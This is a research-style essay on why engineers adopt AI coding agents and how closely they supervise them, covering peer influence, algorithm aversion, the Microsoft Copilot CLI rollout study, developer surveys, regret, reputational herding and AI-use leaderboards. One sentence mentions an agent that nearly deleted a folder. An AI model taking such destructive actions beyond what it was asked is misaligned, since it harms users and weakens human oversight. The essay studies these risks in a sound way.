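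Judek's sample is too small to show whether women or men are more susceptible to peer influence. Judek reports that women accounted for most of the effect, with their use rising from 61% to 76% between the groups while men's rose from 44% to 52%. But neither rise was statistically significant by itself, and the two don't differ significantly from each other.

### When the crowd offers its own answer

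In those two experiments, the crowd's behaviour was a recommendation for the algorithm. Peers have less influence when their judgement competes with an algorithm's. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and then estimated again. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advice was equally good under either label. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

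weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and changes their guess to 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, the advice was always correct, and people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. The gap grew by about 0.04 for difficult photographs. In the second, 514 people received advice from both sources, and the algorithm's advantage came entirely from the difficult photographs. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice under either label, but the drop was larger for the algorithm (about 0.145) than for the crowd (0.11).

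These results count against any general claim that people give other people's views more weight than machines', but they don't contradict the maze experiment, because they concern a different kind of social information. An engineer might start using an agent because colleagues use it, then accept its answer to a hard problem over their opinions. The two effects would reinforce each other on the problems where the engineer is least able to spot an error.

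Whether people prefer advice from a human or an AI seems to depend on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) ran experiments with over 1,100 crowdworkers, labelling identical advice as human or AI. In the main experiments, participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, a person's income bracket or whether a comment was sarcastic. The researchers told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate. In the first three tasks, where about two thirds of participants expected AI to outperform the average person, people changed their answers more often after advice labelled AI. For sarcasm, 80% expected humans to do better, and the human label had more effect. Once people had decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how they used it.

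So people treated two sources differently even when given the same accuracy figure for both. People's expectations about which source suited the task still mattered. Popularity could conceivably change those expectations. It would then affect how people interpret an accuracy figure, as well as competing with that figure for influence.

### Stated accuracy and visible mistakes

Information about accuracy influences people. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), an explanation based on an advice algorithm's accuracy led more people to adopt it early on. When the algorithm failed, more detailed explanations of its accuracy or of the factors it used substantially reduced the drop in adoption.

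But even when people are told clearly that an algorithm is better, some still reject it. Filiz and colleagues offered participants a choice between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance. Success paid €4, so choosing the expert cost 40 cents on average. Some participants imagined a high-stakes job, which was driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files. Others imagined matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. More people rejected the algorithm for the high-stakes jobs, although the odds and the payment were the same. If those jobs had been real, choosing the expert would have made a serious failure more likely.

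Seeing a machine make mistakes can also put people off using it, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business students would perform. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their earnings in ten paid rounds would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

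Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

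Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of these, people predicted which American states had the most airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human and model forecasts. The model was more accurate for 83% of them, but as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it. The researchers call this algorithm aversion.

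Some loss of confidence may have been reasonable, since people could have started out expecting too much of the model, but that would not justify betting on a forecaster they had just watched do worse. These participants reacted strongly to evidence of reliability, and their trust became less well calibrated as a result. So even if evidence of accuracy turned out to influence people more than their peers do, they might still trust a machine too much or too little.

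Peer use might offset this reaction. *Would I regret being different?* cites a 2022 study by Bogard and Shu in which a social norm in favour of using an algorithm reversed algorithm aversion. Such a norm would help people who are rejecting a good tool, but if the agent is unreliable, it could lead people to overlook a warning they should heed.

The aversion may not last, either. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* reports on 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than from a person, but this difference was largest at the start and tended to fade. A half-hour experiment could therefore overstate how long people stay cautious after seeing a mistake.

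In *Task-specific algorithm advice acceptance*, Kaufmann reviews 44 studies with 89,751 participants and finds algorithm aversion in 75% of the 122 tasks they used. This figure is hard to interpret because, as Filiz and colleagues document, researchers define the term differently. Some use it only for rejecting an algorithm that people can recognise as better, while others use it for any general dislike of algorithms. Kaufmann also finds that too few studies follow people over time or consider their expertise, and both gaps matter for professionals who work with an agent every day.

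### From simple algorithms to agents

All these experiments used simple tools or advice with a label attached. Judek's algorithm was a single linear equation. None of the tools could delete a database or send an email, so the results are at best indirect evidence about AI agents.

Peers may deserve more weight with agents than they did in the laboratory, because an agent's reliability varies with the task and its length. Judek could summarise the algorithm's record in one sentence because the algorithm did only one job. An agent's published success rate may be a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular team's work. Colleagues who use the agent on similar work could know more, provided that they have checked the results and that the agent hasn't changed since.

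On the other hand, an agent's mistakes may protect people less because they are often harder to see. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants each forecast next to the true result, but an agent's user often has to look for errors, and a team can't develop an aversion to failures it hasn't noticed.

The experiments by Judek and by Dietvorst and colleagues also combined adoption and delegation, which agent users can decide on separately. Participants who chose the algorithm had to accept all of its forecasts, whereas someone can use an agent and still approve every command. The 13-point difference that Judek found is therefore hard to attribute to either decision alone. Peer influence could well differ between the two, as willingness to choose an AI did in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

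### Designing a decisive experiment

For adoption, experimenters could give engineers a series of jobs and let them choose each time between doing the job themselves and using an agent. The agent's known success rate, *A*, and the share of peers who use it, *S*, would vary independently from job to job. A standard model of the choices would be:

log odds of using the agent = α + β*A* + γ*S*

The ratio γ/β is then the number of percentage points of accuracy that would have the same effect as one percentage point of peer use. Judek's results give a rough value for γ but none for β. The log odds of choosing the algorithm rose by 0.56 when reported use rose by 36 points, so γ is about 0.016 per point. That 36-point rise would have had the same effect as 11 points of accuracy if each point of accuracy added 0.05 to the log odds, or 28 points if each added only 0.02.

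The experimenters should also vary what the peers knew. Some participants would learn that each peer had tested the agent on 20 similar jobs before deciding, and others would learn that the peers had chosen before seeing any results. If participants followed both kinds of peers equally, they would not be using their peers' choices as evidence about the agent.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference the size of Judek's, a study in which each person chooses once needs about 210 people per group, and Judek had 127. Testing whether good accuracy information halves the effect of peers would take four groups of about 1,700 people each. These numbers would be much smaller if each person made many choices.

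Participants would supervise an agent that performs hundreds of small actions, some with planted errors. They could review any action before it took effect, but each review would carry a small penalty. *Adapting to the algorithm* describes a similar arrangement for advice. In that study, 162 students judged the direction of moving dots and could press a key for an algorithm's answer, but doing so added a one-second wait.

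Suppose that a review costs *c*, an error that gets through costs *L*, a fraction *e* of the actions contain errors, and a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of those. Reviewing an action is worthwhile if

*edL* > *c*

If a review costs 1 cent, an error costs 50 cents and reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewing pays whenever more than 2.5% of actions contain errors. The experimenters could give some participants an agent with a 1% error rate and others one with a 10% error rate, and tell each of them that peers review either 10% or 60% of actions. Assuming that participants can't tell which actions are riskier, the two extremes would look like this:

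| Agent's error rate | Peers' review rate | Reviewed if only reliability matters | Reviewed if only peers matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 1% | 60% | None | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | All | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | All | 60% |

Real participants would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they reviewed 30 points more when their peers reviewed more, where pure copying would produce a 50-point increase, and 40 points more when the agent was less reliable, where the best response would be a 100-point increase. They would then have shown 60% of the largest possible response to peers and 40% of the largest possible response to reliability, so peers would have influenced them more.

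Participants would first need a fair chance to learn the agent's error rate, so the experimenters could show each of them 30 actions with the errors marked. About 96% of participants shown the less reliable agent would see at least one error, compared with 26% of those shown the more reliable one. Another group would learn how many peers use the agent but not how closely they check it. If that group reviewed more actions than people who learned nothing about their peers, the engagement result from the maze experiment would extend to oversight.

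The experiment should run for several days, with the error rate rising unannounced from 1% to 10% partway through while the reported peer review rate stays at 10%. Participants who had copied their peers would then review only 20 of the next 200 actions and have a 19% chance of catching no errors. If they didn't check more, they might be following their peers despite the evidence, or they might not have seen any. To separate these explanations, the experimenters could show half the participants, at the end of each day, what the missed errors had cost them.

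## How do AI agents spread through workplaces?

A company that introduces an AI agent rarely varies its accuracy and its popularity separately, as an experimenter could. But the company's records let researchers follow thousands of people deciding whether to use a real agent in their own jobs. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports a study of this kind at Microsoft. In early 2026 the company offered its engineers two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take text instructions in a terminal window and run commands for the user.

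### The Microsoft rollout

The analysis of who adopted agents covers only Copilot CLI. The researchers started with everyone at Microsoft who had a software engineering job title. They left out two large divisions that had broad access to Claude Code, anyone else who held or had lost a Claude Code licence, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. The remaining engineers all faced the same choice of whether to start using Copilot CLI, and the study followed them until 29 April. Microsoft's usage logs and full staff list let the researchers identify non-users, whereas studies of public code have to treat anyone who leaves no trace of an agent as a non-user.

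For each engineer and each week, the researchers recorded whether the engineer opened Copilot CLI for the first time. Once that happened, the engineer left this part of the analysis. The researchers also measured how many of the engineer's colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days. They looked separately at the engineer's direct manager, at colleagues who regularly exchanged code reviews with the engineer, and at the wider group of engineers under the same manager's manager. In outline, their model was:

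log odds of first use this week = week + division + engineer's background + colleagues' recent use

The week term removes the effects of anything that touched the whole company in a given week, such as a holiday or an announcement. The division term removes lasting differences between divisions, such as one division's head promoting the tool from the start. An engineer's background covers seniority, years at Microsoft, how much code they had been submitting, and how often they had used an older version of Copilot in their code editor. The estimates therefore compare engineers with similar backgrounds, in the same division and week, whose colleagues used the tool to different degrees.

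The table gives the main results. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged.

| | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the wider group used it | +216% | +66% |
| At least a quarter of code reviewers used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Engineer had created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |
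| Engineer had used Copilot in the editor on 60 or more days | +83% | −12% to −15% |

In the first three rows, the comparison group is engineers whose colleagues in that category had not used the tool. In the last two, it is engineers who had created no pull requests or had never used Copilot in the editor. Seniority and years at the company made little difference.

These are changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in probability. If an engineer with no colleagues using the tool has a 2% chance of trying it in a given week, raising the odds by 216% makes that chance about 6%. At these constant weekly rates, 18% of engineers with the 2% chance would have tried the tool after ten weeks, compared with 46% of those with the 6% chance. The effects of the three social signals also multiply in the model, so an engineer with all three would have almost nine times the odds of an engineer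 with none.

### Trying the tool and sticking with it

The researchers counted engineers as continuing to use Copilot CLI if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. They conclude that first use is substantially social and continued use substantially "behavioral", meaning it depends more on how people work. The wider group and the manager were less strongly linked to continued use than to first use, and the busiest coders were more likely to keep using the tool. People who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

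That would make sense, since people have the least evidence of their own before they start. But the figures support it less clearly than the study's summary suggests. The strongest link with continued use in the table is still social, at 66%, twice the figure for the busiest coders. For code reviewers, the link hardly weakened. Colleagues may keep people using a tool by answering questions and passing on tricks, which is help rather than social proof. The study also didn't measure the results engineers got from the agent, such as how often it made mistakes, so it can't show that those results determined who kept using it.

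Older research suggests that people who copy others in adopting a technology may later reconsider it. Heshan Sun's 2013 study of herd behaviour followed people from adoption into later use. Those who imitated others played down their own beliefs at first, then drew on them again when they revised their opinion of the technology. Sun found that this did not necessarily lead them to abandon it, and that imitation could be a reasonable way to find a technology that was good enough.

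An engineer may soon reconsider using an agent that is slow or keeps misunderstanding instructions, but not one with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

### Influence, similarity or instructions?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues state that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers in a division don't copy each other, but half the groups work mostly in the terminal and the other half rarely open one. Each week, 6% of the engineers in the terminal groups who haven't yet tried Copilot CLI do so, compared with 2% in the other groups. After eight weeks, 39% of engineers in the terminal groups have tried the tool, compared with 15% in the others. If most of them keep using it, the terminal groups will be over the one-quarter mark and the others under it. The weekly odds of first use are 213% higher in the terminal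 groups, almost exactly the figure Microsoft's researchers found for the wider group.

The researchers' controls would account for some of this, because terminal users might also submit more code. But a control for division can't account for differences between groups within a division. They also couldn't compare each engineer with themselves, as they did when studying output, because a person first tries a tool only once.

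Managers' instructions are another possible explanation. Everyone in the wider group shares a senior manager, who may have told them all to try the tool in the same month. The strongest social link in the study is therefore also the one that a manager's instruction could most easily produce. If engineers mainly copied work they saw up close, their code reviewers might have mattered more than a larger group that includes people they seldom work with. This comparison isn't decisive, though, because the measure for reviewers is noisier. An engineer with four reviewers reaches the one-quarter mark as soon as one of them opens the tool.

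Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a manager who uses a tool may be setting an example but may also have asked the team to use it, and their data don't distinguish these possibilities. Some coverage of the study overlooks this uncertainty. The technology publication LeadDev summarised the result as adoption spreading "through peers, not mandates". The blogger Austin Henley, who cites the result alongside Granovetter's threshold model, writes that managers had "an even bigger effect" than code reviewers.

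Colleagues could also spread a tool just by making people aware of it. Someone who sees a reviewer use Copilot CLI may try it out of curiosity, without taking the reviewer's use as evidence that it works well. Trying a tool that the employer already provides takes a few minutes, so an engineer doesn't need to trust it first. The study defines first use as opening the tool once, so this measure doesn't distinguish engineers who were curious from those who were convinced that the tool works well.

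The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells the tool, encourages its staff to use AI, and benefits if other companies follow the paper's advice to make colleagues' use of agents visible. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure. Their employer's interest is a reason to want an independent replication, but only an employer could have supplied such complete records. A company could get a clearer answer by giving randomly selected engineers early access and checking whether their colleagues then adopted the tool sooner than the colleagues of engineers who had to wait. Random selection would rule out both homophily and instructions as explanations for any difference.

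### When following others pays

*Informational Cascades in IT Adoption*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies cascade theory to managers choosing between two competing technologies and adds the option of waiting. The best-informed manager gains least by waiting and so chooses first. Everyone else copies that choice, so the whole group is wrong whenever the first manager is, which happens 25% of the time in the article's example.

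Bikhchandani and colleagues also pointed out that herds are harder to break up when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Competition can have the opposite effect. In the late 1990s, many American telecoms companies built national fibre-optic networks at the same time, and the resulting glut made each network less profitable.

Coding agents probably become somewhat more useful as colleagues adopt them. Teams often write guidance files that explain a project's conventions to an agent, and store them with the code. The first engineer to use an agent on a project may have to write this file, which later engineers can then use. Engineers at Microsoft also told the researchers that they used the agents to build tools and documentation for their teams. So the link between colleagues' use of an agent and an engineer's first use of it could partly reflect how useful the agent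 had become, not only its popularity.

The article also considers whether managers can correct a cascade by talking to earlier adopters. According to the article, competitors may have no reason to tell the truth, though members of the same project team usually do. Even truthful adopters may not know whether a technology was worth adopting, since the results can take years to appear. Engineers at the same company have fairly good reason to be truthful with each other, but they may know how much time an agent saved them without knowing what errors it left behind.

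Murphy-Hill and colleagues have evidence that the engineers were copying something useful. They took engineers who were using either agent in the first full week of January and estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who never used one. The early adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, they found no significant difference. The gain lasted, at about 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

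This gain was measured among people who were already using an agent at the start of the period, so it doesn't show how much later adopters benefited. A separate analysis compares each engineer's output across weeks for everyone who adopted either agent. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. The researchers treat this as an association, since people may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier.

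More merged pull requests do not necessarily mean better software, because engineers can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may miss costs such as added complexity. They cite a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an earlier coding agent. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that those projects sped up in the first two months, while code complexity and warnings from automated checks increased over time.

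The count is an even weaker measure of supervision. A merged pull request has usually passed some kind of review, but the count doesn't measure how carefully anyone read it. If a whole team merged 24% more pull requests in the same number of review hours, each would get 19% less of a reviewer's time on average. The count would be the same if the team had hired another reviewer and checked everything as thoroughly as before.

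### Beyond Microsoft

Robbes and colleagues estimated how far coding agents had spread across GitHub, where many programmers share code. They searched 128,018 established projects for traces of agents, such as files of guidance for an agent or notes naming one as co-author of a change. By 21 February 2026, about a year after the first widely used coding agents appeared, 22.2% of the projects had such traces.

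Their higher estimate, 28.7%, allows for hidden use. Among projects that had files for an agent, or listed such files to be kept private, only 61% also had changes visibly made with one. The researchers assumed that the same share of agent users was visible among projects without such files, and scaled up their count for those projects accordingly. They call the result a very rough approximation. Developers can turn off the co-author notes, so anyone who judges an agent's popularity from public code will probably underestimate it.

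Homophily could bias studies of GitHub too. Agent files or references to them appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. If new projects tend to be linked to one another, they would seem to have copied each other even if they hadn't.

The adoption rate counts a project the same way whether it uses an agent for one change in a hundred or for most of its work. Among projects with agent files and visible agent activity, 24% had agents involved in more than a fifth of changes. The rate also doesn't distinguish between projects whose developers approve every command and those whose developers approve none. But some projects publish configuration files that list the actions an agent may take without approval. Researchers could use these files to test whether developers loosen permissions after people they work with do, which would be much closer to a study of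 how delegation spreads.

Other workplace evidence on peer influence is weaker than Microsoft's. PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more* reports on an article that Microsoft researchers wrote for Harvard Business Review. Among employees in the top quarter of AI use, 88% described their local peers as highly influential, compared with 50% in the bottom quarter. Influential peers may have increased people's use, but heavy users probably also talk about AI more and so notice their peers' influence more. PEX Network also describes a 1,100-person division of a services company in which heavy users cluster together and light users are often surrounded by other light users. Peer influence would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if people who do similar work were close together in the network.

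### Use, trust and supervision in surveys

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports results from an annual survey of developers by the programming site Stack Overflow. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%. This suggests that trust is not the main reason people use these tools.

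Use of AI tools could rise while trust in them falls if developers adopted them because of their colleagues or employers, despite their own doubts. The same could happen if the newest users were the most sceptical. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), actual use rose from 62% of developers to 79%. If 43% of the earlier users trusted the tools and none of the new ones did, trust among users would fall to about 34% without anyone changing their mind. A developer who checks the output can also sensibly use a tool they don't trust.

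People who use AI more often seem to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a survey in which 38% of daily users said that a lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or people with fewer doubts may have started using AI daily.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), over 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, which the site presents as a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures are hard to compare. The largest group, 48% of respondents, trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Another 16% trust it only for low-risk work, and just 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. These answers are closer to calibrated trust than a plain yes or no would be, because they depend on the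 task and on whether respondents can check the result.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's survey choose to take part, and that its question about AI use changed in 2026. The surveys therefore show broad patterns better than they measure year-to-year changes.

Developers have generally adopted agents faster than they have given up control of them. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 people surveyed in April 2026 used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. The rise in use may not be exact, because the share of respondents who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

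Developers also limit which work they give to AI. In the annual survey later that year, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems (Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026)). It makes sense to extend an agent's freedom in this order, since people spot mistakes more easily in familiar code and a failure on a live system usually does more damage.

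Microsoft's researchers did not measure how closely engineers supervised the agent, and Stack Overflow did not ask in its surveys whether colleagues influenced how closely people supervise agents. The survey answers also don't show how carefully people check, since an engineer who approves every command without reading it could truthfully say that the agent never runs on autopilot.

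## Why else do people follow others' use of AI?

The booking team might switch off its agent's approval prompts because it assumes its neighbours have good evidence that the agent is safe. But its engineers may also fear having an accident after refusing to do what everyone else did. Their manager may not want to be the only cautious one, or the company may be counting how much each team uses the agent. The team's settings would look the same in each case. But evidence about the agent's reliability could change the mind of a team that is learning from its neighbours, and have no effect on a team whose bonuses depend on keeping up with them.

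### Regret and blame

People tend to regret a bad outcome more if it followed an unusual choice, because they can easily imagine having done the normal thing instead. For example, most people expect a driver who is robbed by a hitchhiker to feel worse if they don't usually pick up hitchhikers. People can therefore follow the majority to avoid regret, without assuming that the majority is well informed.

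*Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) reports five experiments, carried out with Suzanne Shu, on whether this explains people's aversion to algorithms. In the first, 1,168 people read about a patient called Smith, who could have a doctor or an algorithm analyse a blood test. Participants were told which of the two nearly always did this analysis. The analysis Smith chose missed a blood disorder, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how much Smith would likely regret the choice. Going against usual practice added 1.14 points, about twice as much as choosing the algorithm (0.58). When algorithms usually did the analysis, people expected Smith to regret choosing the doctor more than choosing the algorithm.

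In the second experiment, 548 people also said which method they would choose for a test of their own. They were 44 percentage points more likely to reject the method Smith had used when it was the unusual one. But expected regret accounted for only about a sixth of the norm's effect. Some of the rest could be ordinary learning, since Bogard acknowledges that people may take a method's popularity as a sign that it is more accurate.

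In the fifth experiment, 911 people each saw ten forecasts of baseball players' performance. The forecasts were the same for everyone, but some people were told they came from a talent scout and others that they came from an algorithm. Participants then read either that teams normally relied on scouts or that teams normally relied on algorithms, and chose which source would determine a real cash bonus. The odds of switching away from the source they had seen were more than six times higher if teams didn't normally rely on it. So norms can change choices when real money is at stake, but this experiment doesn't separate regret from learning either, because participants had seen only one source's record and could have inferred from the norm that the other was better.

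*Would I regret being different?* describes a related experiment by Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, in which 245 people in the UK imagined being new employees at a consulting firm. In the story, their superior or their colleagues usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. The story then had them consult one of the two for a report, which the client disliked. The table shows their average regret on a five-point scale, combining the superior and colleague versions.

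| | Others ask the analyst | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Overall, breaking the norm raised regret by 0.25 points and using AI raised it by 0.89. Using AI added less regret when it was the norm (about 0.6 points) than when it wasn't (1.1). It made no significant difference whether the norm came from a superior or from colleagues, though the researchers suspect their story made the two seem too similar.

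Nearly all the extra regret from breaking the norm came from people who used AI when others didn't. People who asked the analyst when everyone else used AI regretted their choice hardly more than those who asked the analyst when everyone else did too. If real choices follow the same pattern, fear of regret would discourage people from being the first to use AI but would do little to push the last holdouts to use it.

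The experiment measured the regret people imagined feeling after a failure, not whether they used AI. Participants never chose between the AI and the analyst, and nobody in the story supervised an agent. Participants' written comments suggest that blame matters too. When the analyst had been consulted even though the norm was to use AI, comments repeatedly blamed the analyst. An engineer who approves a harmful command may have no one else to blame, whereas a team that copied its neighbours' settings can point out that others did the same.

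Norms also affect how harshly people judge others' mistakes. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 594 people read about a test of college admissions in which either a human officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When humans normally did the job, people rated the seriousness of the algorithm's mistakes at 5.01 out of 6 and the officer's at 4.23. When algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap narrowed mainly because people judged the human more harshly. Once most teams let their agents run unsupervised, a team that approves every command and still has an accident might get less sympathy than it would today.

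### Reputation

Managers may also copy one another to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who want to be seen as good judges may rationally ignore their own information and imitate other managers, even though this leads to worse decisions overall. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either a good or a poor judge but doesn't know which. Employers assess them by their choices and by how the investment turns out.

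For example, suppose the heads of Accounts and Billing decide in turn whether to let an agent run without approval. The agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each head is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge. Good judges all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while poor judges are only guessing. Once everyone knows whether the agent was safe, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the head of Billing is a good judge:

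| | Billing was right | Billing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as Accounts | 65% | 46% |
| Different choice from Accounts | 53% | 13% |

The head of Billing's reputation falls from 50% to 46% if Accounts is wrong too, but to 13% if Billing alone is wrong. Two good judges would have seen the same evidence and agreed, so if the two disagree, at least one is a poor judge. If both are wrong, they may both be good judges who saw the same misleading evidence. Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes this as sharing the blame in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

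If the head of Billing's evidence contradicts Accounts' choice, the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. But copying Accounts gives the head of Billing an average reputation of 56%, compared with 33% for going against Accounts. Even with further evidence that nobody else could see, the head of Billing would need to be about 88% sure that Accounts was wrong before disagreeing gave a better average reputation than copying. These figures assume that employers take the choice at face value. Employers who realise that the head of Billing would have copied Accounts anyway learn nothing from the choice about the agent or the head of Billing.

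Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if good judges had some evidence in common. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in special cases, such as when both outcomes start out equally likely. Otherwise, managers can herd even if their evidence is independent, because each wants to choose whatever is most likely to turn out right.

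That can lead teams to delegate too early when an accident would do much more harm than a success would do good. Suppose again that the loss is four times the gain, so a team should be more than 80% sure before it switches off the prompts. Everyone starts out 65% sure that the agent is reliable, and each team's trial is 70% accurate. Accounts has a good trial, which takes it to 81%, and it delegates. Billing has a bad trial, which brings its estimate back to 65%, so it should keep its prompts. But if the head of Billing's reputation depends only on whether the decision proves right, delegating has a 65% chance of proving right and keeping the prompts has only 35%, so the head will delegate despite having judged the agent's reliability correctly.

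### The penalty for using AI

Concern for reputation can also make people use AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. A human resources specialist's ratings would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's. Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for the others.

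Making workers' reliance on the AI visible did not improve their checking. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right, and they became no better at deciding when to follow the AI. If a company tracks how often its staff overrule an agent, they might likewise overrule it more often without catching more errors.

The workers' choices of public feedback suggest they feared looking unsure of their own judgement. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy. A companion experiment found that such concerns can reduce AI use even when no money is at stake, so some people may want approval for its own sake.

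Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, also found that using AI can harm a person's reputation. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes their four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used the tool. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent.

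The penalty depends on the judge and the task. Among people acting as hiring managers, those who didn't use AI tended to favour candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. The penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI. Participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, so the effect could be weaker between colleagues who know each other's work. But a penalty also appeared when people reviewed actual code. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, although the code was identical.

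Such penalties give people a reason to hide their use of AI. In *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, fear of seeming less competent and anxiety about disclosure were the two strongest predictors of concealment. But Atlassian, which sells workplace software, reports that nearly 80% of knowledge workers are entirely open about their AI use with managers and peers. People who hide it at work may also hide it in a survey, so the true share could be lower.

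When people hide their use of AI, their colleagues underestimate how common it is. If 60% of a department uses an agent and a third of those users hide it, only 40% of the department appears to use it, so most people seem not to. Colleagues also learn less from the hidden users' experience. For example, an engineer who keeps quiet about using an agent can't easily warn others that it nearly deleted a folder.

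### Targets and leaderboards

Atlassian found that the impression of AI users as lazy almost disappeared in companies that celebrate AI use. In companies that also rank their staff by how much AI they use, employees may have a reason to exaggerate their use.

*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard of AI use covering the company's more than 85,000 staff. The leaderboard counted tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and gave the 250 heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees kept agents running for hours to raise their totals. Its creator took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported it, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

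The top user on the leaderboard used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 108,000 per second. Agents often process the same files many times, so much of this was probably repeated text, but no one could have read more than a tiny fraction of it. A ranking by tokens rewards people for running more agents than they can supervise.

Formal expectations added to the pressure. In 2025, Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January 2026 the company changed its performance reviews to offer its best performers bonuses of 200% or more. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process AI tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, defended high spending by saying that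 his best engineer had become five to ten times more productive.

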